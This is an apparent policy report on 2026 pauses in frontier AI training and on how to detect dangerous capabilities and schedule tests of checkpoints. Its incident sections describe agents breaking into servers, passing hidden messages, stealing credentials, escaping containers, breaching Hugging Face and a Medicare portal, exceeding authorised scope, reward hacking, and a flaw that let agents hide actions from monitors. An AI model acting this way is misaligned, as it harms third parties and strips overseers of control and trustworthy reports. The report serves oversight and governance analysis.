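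Anthropic's summer halt came after its models reached outside computer systems during misconfigured cyber tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. The halt did not cover pretraining or lower-risk environments. It did not noticeably delay Anthropic's products, since the company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*.

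Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary changes of pace a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He wanted companies to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was planned in advance. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more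 than a few months apart, but the AI Futures Project's model suggests that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Anthropic postponed only the start of one training run. Its research continued, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to reassign staff and rebuild its security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adding significant new algorithms to training, it also assesses whether they are safe and whether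 people can still monitor models that use them.

Moving senior staff off pretraining and reinforcement learning may slow Anthropic more than the postponed date does, because it affects the research behind every later run. The published figures are too coarse to show the size of the slowdown. Anthropic has not said how many people remain on those teams, and some of the staff who moved are working on training environments and data, which could make the next model more capable as well as safer.

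Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He named no test that the company must pass.

Anthropic has also held back finished models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused launches among the company's voluntary measures. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, reports that Anthropic is delaying the general release of some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company had already withheld Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it need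 not slow training, since the company can still use the model itself.

### The stops compared

| Halt | What stopped | What carried on | Length | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research inference that could run code or reach the internet | Research without those tools | Undated; eased workload by workload | 18 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | No end date; Astra's release began on 3 September | 7 August |
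| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August | 18 August; restart in September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | Customers' use of released models; agents testing the defences | 11 days | By 25 September; restart on 23 October |
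| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Pretraining and lower-risk environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next pretraining run | Research and releases | At least six weeks | 26 October |

The 7 August halt covered one model, or at most its lineage. The others covered one planned run, a class of risky work, or the company's most capable models as a group. None bound another developer. Lifland and colleagues suggested a strict halt as a stopgap, in which a company stops everything except customer use, but neither company is known to have done this.

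OpenAI made these exemptions because it needed small training runs to gather evidence about alignment and its strongest agents to find holes in its sandboxes. If a halt ends when a developer proves something, the developer must still be able to gather the evidence. The exemption is narrow only if someone can distinguish gathering that evidence from ordinary capabilities research, and in all these cases the developer itself drew that line.

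The lengths of OpenAI's and Anthropic's halts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning on models close to release, while Anthropic postponed a run that it had not begun. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much as Anthropic chose to. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic. Including the hold on OpenAI's largest run would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

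### What rivals released during the stops

OpenAI's competitors kept launching models. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five days after OpenAI halted Astra work, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's training pause. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

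These releases are weak evidence that a short halt makes a developer lose its position. Rivals had finished training the models before the halt, so they would probably have released them whatever OpenAI did. A better measure would be how much training each company completed during those 11 days, but none of them has published that.

OpenAI's model reached the internet on 20 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days later. The public heard about OpenAI's pause only around the 25th, so Anthropic could not have taken it into account unless OpenAI had warned it privately. Coordinated pausing of the kind Alaga and Schuett propose would depend on OpenAI telling other developers within hours.

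Anthropic launched two models on 9 November, around the time it had originally planned to begin pretraining the next one, so customers saw no gap in releases. The delay will affect them only when the postponed model would have been ready, probably months from now.

### Whether outsiders could check

Tech Trenches argues against taking these halts on trust. It says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the plan and the delay, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

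A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its compute on post-training them anyway, in which case the delay would be a relabeled part of the ordinary development cycle. Another replied that such a public statement would make a deception egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. The prospect of whistleblowing gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a generous description of a schedule that was already slipping, because an employee might see nothing to report.

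Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the filing disclosed that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining its next base model by over a month so that it could better protect its weights against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes this as a pause in training. By Amodei's dates, though, no run had begun, and Anthropic announced the postponement before the original start date.

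That timing makes it less likely that Anthropic made up the delay in late November to accompany an essay. Tech Trenches also argues that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The two accounts are compatible on length, since six weeks is more than a month. The filing, as reported, gives protecting weights and intellectual property as the reason, while the essay adds the quality of the model's alignment. In the filing, Anthropic also presented delays as a business risk that could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

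The prospectus does not establish the original start date. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, beginning on 1 January would mean a delay of almost nine weeks. A six-week delay would imply a planned start on 20 November. Anthropic has described the delay only as "at least" six weeks, so outsiders cannot work out which date is right. The filing also does not rule out that the original date was only provisional.

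Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

OpenAI's record is better in one respect. It disclosed its September pause while the pause was in force and later published the restart date, though 22 days late. Outsiders can also confirm part of the work it did during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI tested its defences seriously, but it does not show which training runs stopped or for how long.

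OpenAI has responded more fully to doubts about its conduct by describing its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections for public release. Readers can judge from this whether the safeguards sound sensible, but they need records of chip use to know whether a halt took place.

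Anthropic relies more on outsiders. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. He also wants a law, because he does not think anyone should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In principle, they could read the original training schedule, monitor the chips and confirm the day the run begins.

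Outsiders have made two stays inside the companies so far, both for other purposes. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI, which stopped some of its Astra work during that time. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers were assessing the company's monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July. They had access to internal code, documents and some staff, and worked under escort on devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

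METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. The evaluators expect future reviews to be more transparent, but companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors.

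METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how fast capabilities were advancing, and it finished just before November, when Anthropic had meant to begin pretraining. To confirm the delay, an evaluator would have needed to see the schedule before Anthropic changed it, and would now need to be present in January with permission to publish the start date. Anthropic has not announced such an arrangement, and Tech Trenches points out that the essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14-day waiting period or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

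## Measuring how long a capability goes undetected

Even if outsiders can confirm that a halt took place, someone first has to notice early enough that one is due. Testers found the named capability in developer A's day-60 checkpoint. They had last tested for it on day 40, and nobody knows yet when it first appeared.

The detection lag is the time from when a capability first exists in some checkpoint to when the people who can order a halt learn of it. A's run continues during the lag and afterward, until someone gives the order and the chips stop.

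| Stage | What has to happen | What governs how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The capability first exists in a checkpoint | Nothing; this starts the clock |
| Testing | Testers examine a checkpoint that has it | How often they test, and whether a test for it exists |
| Elicitation | The test draws the capability out | The tools, settings and effort behind the test |
| Confirmation | Somebody rules out a mistake or a harmless explanation | The judgement of whoever is on duty |
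| Reporting | The result reaches the authority | Whether there is a named recipient and a deadline |
| Order | The authority orders a halt | Who has the power, and how much proof they want |
| Stop | The runs end | How well the developer knows where its copies are running |

Several of the best-documented delays of 2026 arose late in this sequence, after somebody had already noticed something wrong.

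### Whether capabilities appear suddenly

If a capability grows steadily, the day-40 test should already show part of it, but if it arrives within a few days of training, a clean result on day 40 is very weak evidence that the model will still lack it on day 45.

Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose that a break-in takes 20 steps in a row and that the model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 97%. Its chance of completing the break-in is

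0.80^20 ≈ 1%, then 0.90^20 ≈ 12%, then 0.97^20 ≈ 54%.

If testers count only completed break-ins, scores stay near zero and then jump. Scoring the steps within each break-in shows steady progress instead, which gives early warning, provided someone has thought to test those steps. The jump is still real for whoever owns the system under attack.

The newest evidence for sudden emergence is the series of mathematical results that followed OpenAI's upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki recalls in OpenAI's post that the results arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in deep learning research and could bring a wave of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, a trigger based on AI speeding up AI research could go from unmet to met between two tests.

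The mathematics episode is weaker evidence of a sudden gain in ability than it seems. OpenAI was comparing one model with its replacement, so an ability that grew steadily between the two would have looked sudden. An open problem is also an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, since an almost correct proof counts as a failure.

The claim that nobody can predict where an ability will appear has better support. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's loss curve. That could be true even if every capability grew gradually. Pachocki adds that loss has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach that floor. If so, testers who examined a model each time its loss fell by a fixed amount would miss more between tests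 as time went on.

### Whether anybody is looking for it

If testers examine a checkpoint every 20 days and the capability is equally likely to appear on any day, it goes undetected for 10 days on average and 20 at most. The 20-day limit applies only to capabilities that have a test. The next abilities Pachocki expects may not have one, and could go unnoticed through any number of scheduled tests.

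Company policies do little to close this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The study scored written commitments, so some companies may do more exploratory testing than they promise. Several have also rewritten their policies since.

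OpenAI tested for one dangerous behaviour only months after it first appeared in training. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the agent tried to get to the internet by breaking into Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research environment. After that attack, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI published those results in September, about four months after the spreadsheet task. Customers had been using Sol since at least July. The test measures a tendency, whereas most proposed triggers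 name a skill, but a rule could include it as a warning sign.

### The elicitation gap

Even a well-chosen test can miss a capability if the testers set it up badly. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, a harness being the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that it withholds from the public:

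| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

If a rule set its trigger at 80% on this test, Astra would set off the halt at every effort level with one harness and at none with the other. Testers needed to know which settings suited the model, and the developer is most likely to know that. A bigger budget would not have helped, since the 62.7% run cost more (about $26,000) than the 99.9% run (about $19,000).

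ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies on the same terms. But an administrator deciding whether to halt training needs to know what anyone could get the model to do, and so should use the higher score.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July, with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

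Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. Strands, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, ran the model on its own harness. The 99.95% is self-reported, and the comparison would be unfair if Strands used the public games, which anyone can practise on.

Researchers knew about the problem by 2023, when Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed what they called post-training enhancements, such as better prompting and access to tools. They estimated that most of these improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The 2026 results are more troubling for a triggered halt because the model weights and the date were identical, and only the harness and its settings differed.

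Weak elicitation also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. With ARC Prize's generic setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. A tester with no other evidence would have concluded that the skill arrived with Astra. But Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which suggests that it already had much of the skill. ARC Prize reports something close to sudden emergence within single games, where frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules.

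These games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the size of the gap may not carry over to tests of dangerous skills. But long hacking operations also depend on remembering what has been tried, so the gap could be just as wide there.

Safeguards can hide behaviour in a similar way. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluation, ExploitGym, without its product filters to see the most its models could do. It later measured how often models attacked the infrastructure around that evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. Someone who tested only the finished product would probably have seen no attacks. Models that recognise a test may also show less than they can do.

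### After somebody has noticed

OpenAI's technical report dates many of the events around the Hugging Face attack to the minute, so the delays can be traced. Agents began leaving messages for one another on the Artifactory server on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents exploited an unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

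The agents carried on until the server failed late on 4 July. Responders found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, rebuilt the server and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered, about six weeks after the internal team had seen it.

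OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. More frequent testing would not have helped on 27 June, because staff already had the relevant evidence and judged it harmless. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced in August addresses this.

The delay also affected the models. The research model that drove most of the attack had access to the message board and, by accident, the internet during its training runs. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that cheating had increased over those runs. In one task, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the reward it received reinforced the trick. A capability or habit can therefore grow during reinforcement learning because nobody noticed it.

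Stopping was also slow, even though OpenAI had full control of its own chips. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and inference for the research model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that had been running with little traffic. A lineage-specific halt on A would depend on A keeping a better list of its checkpoints than OpenAI did.

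OpenAI is also defining who may pause or terminate an activity after an incident of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

Notifying a government took longest of all. In June, OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed an address that the government agency Services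 Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend then added to the delay. The cybersecurity team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. The institute was among the last to know, although a body of that kind is the most likely to administer a triggered halt.

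The email also turned out to be wrong about credentials. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing them, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later company statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the access and for the company's handling of the response. An authority that waits for a complete account will lose weeks, but the first message may contain errors, which is a further reason to make the first stop provisional.

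Some of the reporting delay would be easy to remove. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A halt rule could name an office staffed around the clock and give developers a reporting deadline counted in hours.

### The delays in the 2026 incidents

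Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the breaches preceding the company's summer halt affected three organisations and dated back to April. The table compares the known delays.

| Incident | Began | First known report to those affected or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
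| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Agents' message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | 5 August | 85 days |
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | About 25 September | About 5 days |

The Medicare figure, the one usually quoted, mixes time zones. In Australian time, the break-in happened early on 19 June and the email arrived early on 10 September, 83 days later.

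The Hugging Face delay was short largely because the company noticed the attack itself. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies discovered the link on 20 July, when they compared evidence and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI's staff had just discovered. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's systems missed the Medicare breach altogether, and that Prime Minister Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

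The time it takes to detect an incident is only a rough guide to how long a capability goes undetected. An incident's delay is measured from when a model does something that leaves a record, and the model could probably have done it earlier. Incidents that nobody has found are missing from the table, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. A capability that no model has used also has no victim to report it. If A's checkpoint can guide a novice through building a weapon but has never done so, no outside company will see strange traffic and raise the alarm.

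Other differences could mean that a capability would come to light sooner than these incidents did. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records without knowing what kind of problem to look for, whereas a test for a specific capability could give an answer in days. Companies may also delay disclosing an incident for security reasons that would not apply to a test result. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". The delays in the table could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a capability would go undetected, and five incidents at two companies are too few to tell which.

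Testers can measure A's own lag more directly. Once they have found the capability on day 60, they can run the same test, with the same harness, on any checkpoints A has kept since day 40. If A kept one for each day, they can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which will identify the day the capability appeared in about five tests. This assumes that a capability, once present, stays present.

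### Who can see what, and when

The developer can see nearly everything before anyone else does. It holds the checkpoints, the records of what agents did and the models' written reasoning, and it can review them months later, as OpenAI did in August. But relying on the developer works only if it looks and then admits what it finds.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to correct for that. They would report incidents in real time, according to Holland & Knight, and Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. One could have seen the 27 June alert as it came in.

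OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the first messages in May, the takeover of the server on 26 June and the break-out of 19 July. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended. It improved the public record but came far too late to stop a run. To report sooner, an evaluator would need to receive the same alerts as the on-call staff and have permission to pass them to the authority without asking the company first.

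A government institute usually sees only the models that a developer chooses to send. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the July disclosure, and had found models like it increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Medicare breach also involved an internal-only model. An institute that tests only models due for release would have missed both. If it tested through the ordinary product, its results would also reflect the safeguards that made OpenAI's models look a hundred times better behaved. The advantage of an institute is that it can receive results from A, B and C and notice a capability appearing at all three.

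Suppose the capability first appears in A's model on day 45, and A's testers find it on day 60 and confirm it on day 62. If an embedded evaluator may report it directly, the authority can learn of it on day 62, 17 days after it appeared. By then A's model has received another 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If A finishes its own review first and takes as long to write to the government as OpenAI did after documenting the Medicare breach, the report arrives on day 91, after A's 90-day run has ended.

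## Testing checkpoints while a model is in training

A's testers tested for the capability on day 40 and not again until day 60, which accounts for most of the 17-day lag. A halt rule therefore has to set the test dates. It also has to define what counts as a test, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run may fail at things the finished model will do easily.

### From a saved checkpoint to a decision

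For each test, A would work through these steps:

1. Choose the test points. A fixes them before the run begins, as dates or amounts of compute, and gives the list to the administrators. If A could pick them along the way, it could test just before the stages where it expected trouble.
2. Save the checkpoint. The training program saves checkpoints anyway, so this costs little more than storage. A keeps one copy where the training team cannot alter it.
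3. Post-train a copy. A raw checkpoint is good at continuing text and bad at following instructions or using tools. The main run goes on while a separate team gives the copy a short course of post-training.
4. Screen the copy with automated tests, such as hacking exercises with known solutions. These take about a day.
5. Run full tests if the screen is positive. Specialists spend weeks trying to draw the capability out, sometimes with human volunteers who attempt a harmless version of the task with the model's help.
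6. Compare the results with those of earlier models on the same tests and settings.
7. Decide whether the run continues, continues with more frequent tests, or freezes.

The order of steps 4 and 5 saves money and specialists' time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests that staff can repeat often with slower "deep dives" by experts. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to divide the work between organisations, with private auditors running the many tests that involve little sensitive information and public bodies with security clearances examining the critical risks.

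Step 3 is the hardest to get right. The finished model may receive months of reinforcement learning, and A cannot repeat that for every checkpoint. It can give each copy the same short course and use its previous model to estimate how much full post-training would add. Suppose the previous model scored 130 on a capability index after the short course and 142 after full post-training. If the day-60 copy scores 140 after the short course, testers should expect about 152 from the finished model and compare that with the trigger. That estimate is probably too low if A's post-training methods have improved since the previous model.

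Testers also need more than one version of a model. According to a summary in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities and testing it with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what a thief could do with stolen weights, and tests with them show what a customer could do.

A copy trained to be good at hacking is more dangerous than the run it came from, so A needs secure sandboxes before its first test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been taking part in a cyber evaluation.

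### How often company policies called for tests

The earliest policies tied tests to effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, dated 18 December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, said the company would test after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

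These companies used multiples because each doubling of compute tends to improve pretraining loss by a roughly similar amount. Multiples made sense for comparing one generation of models with the next, which might use many times as much compute. They suit a single run less well, because the final doubling takes half the run.

Later policies are looser about timing. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold step as one sign that a model needed a new assessment, but lengthened the calendar limit from three months to six. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its policy around periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold step with regular tests, each with an alert threshold meant to warn that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next test. Linking the threshold to the schedule is sensible, because a developer that tests less often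 has to set the alert lower. But outsiders can't tell from the word "regular" when to expect a result.

OpenAI now ties its decisions mainly to stages of development. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level during development needs safeguards at once, whether or not the company plans to release it. In November 2026 OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says that throughout training it requires evidence of aligned behaviour and measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. A's whole 90-day run would fall within the research stage, so the stage reviews alone would not produce a result on day 60.

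METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that evaluations across companies typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment, though "during training" could mean every week or only once.

Companies may have a legal reason to be vague about how often they test. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to test regularly is much harder to clearly break than a promise to test at every doubling. The fine is small, though, compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

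### The 90-day run under each schedule

A trains at a constant 10^25 FLOP a day, so compute rises in proportion to time. If the last step falls on the final day, a rule that requires a test every time compute rises by a factor of k leaves a final gap of

90 × (1 − 1/k) days.

The table leaves out tests in the first week under the compute rules, when the model is still weak.

| Rule | Test days | Longest gap |
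|---|---|---|
| Every sixfold rise | 15 and 90 | 75 days |
| Every fourfold rise | About 22 and 90 | About 67 days |
| Every doubling | About 11, 22, 45 and 90 | 45 days |
| Every three months | 90 | 90 days |
| Every week | 7, 14 and so on to 84, then 90 | 7 days |

Even the doubling rule leaves the model untested during the second half of the run, when it is strongest. The last 45 days may bring no more progress than days 22 to 45, since each period contains only one doubling. But a model is most likely to cross a dangerous threshold late in the run, and 45 days is a long time for a thief or a careless employee to have access to it.

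The real dates would be less regular, because a developer measures the increase from the last model it tested. Suppose this model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and A's methods have not improved since. A fourfold rise would require 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the whole run, so A would not have to test before the run ended. If A's methods are now twice as efficient, the fourfold step falls on day 60, and if they are three times as efficient, it falls on day 40. A makes the efficiency estimate itself, and an honest disagreement over whether the factor is two or three would move the test by 20 days.

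Weekly tests avoid that dispute. If the capability appeared on day 45, A would save the next scheduled checkpoint on day 49, then spend two days post-training a copy and one day screening it. It would find the capability on day 52, rather than after day 90 under the fourfold rule in the table.

The chips for weekly tests would probably be cheap. Suppose that post-training a copy takes 5,000 chips for two days and screening takes 1,000 chips for one day. At $2 per chip-hour, each test costs

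(5,000 × 48 + 1,000 × 24) × $2 = $528,000.

Thirteen tests cost about $6.9 million, or 1.6% of the $432 million that A spends on chips for the run. These figures are assumptions, and testing could cost several times more for a model that needs long practice before it shows what it can do. A could save money by skipping tests in the early weeks, since a checkpoint much weaker than a model that earlier testers had cleared is unlikely to produce surprising results.

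Full tests are harder to fit in. The EU's code of practice, which the next part describes, treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations of serious risks. If A starts a full test of the day-60 checkpoint and keeps training, the result arrives on day 88, when the model has received 47% more compute than the checkpoint tested. If A freezes the run instead, 100,000 chips stand idle for 28 days, at a cost of about $134 million unless A finds other work for them. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers plan such work in advance and avoid promising release dates. A rule could also let A keep training for a few days after a positive screen while testers repeat it, and require a freeze only if the repeat is also positive.

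### Schedules set or approved by public bodies

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, but they must describe and justify them in a safety framework that they send to the EU's AI Office. If the lighter tests raise concerns, the company must look more closely. The company does a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and it may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable.

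The Code therefore requires companies to have a testing schedule but doesn't specify one. A company could justify either the doubling rule or weekly tests, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the justification was good enough. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the EU and California rules, apply to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. On that wording, a checkpoint that nobody has deployed would fall outside them.

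Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national institutes, rather than the developer, would approve the intervals between tests. The institutes or other public bodies would also run some of the tests, with access to the model's inner workings. An institute could accept A's doubling rule up to day 45 and insist on weekly tests afterwards. The drawback is that the same institute might have to assess several frontier runs at once, with specialists whom the companies also want to hire.

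The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website sets no testing intervals, because its agency can demand checkpoints at any time. The developer could not prepare for a known date, but a busy agency might not ask often enough. The draft also has the developer submit its training code before the run starts. The agency approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any it makes. This suggests testing after changes to training, as well as at points set by compute. If A adds a new set of hacking exercises on day 50, the model's abilities could change quickly while compute rises at the usual rate, so testers should test it again soon afterward.

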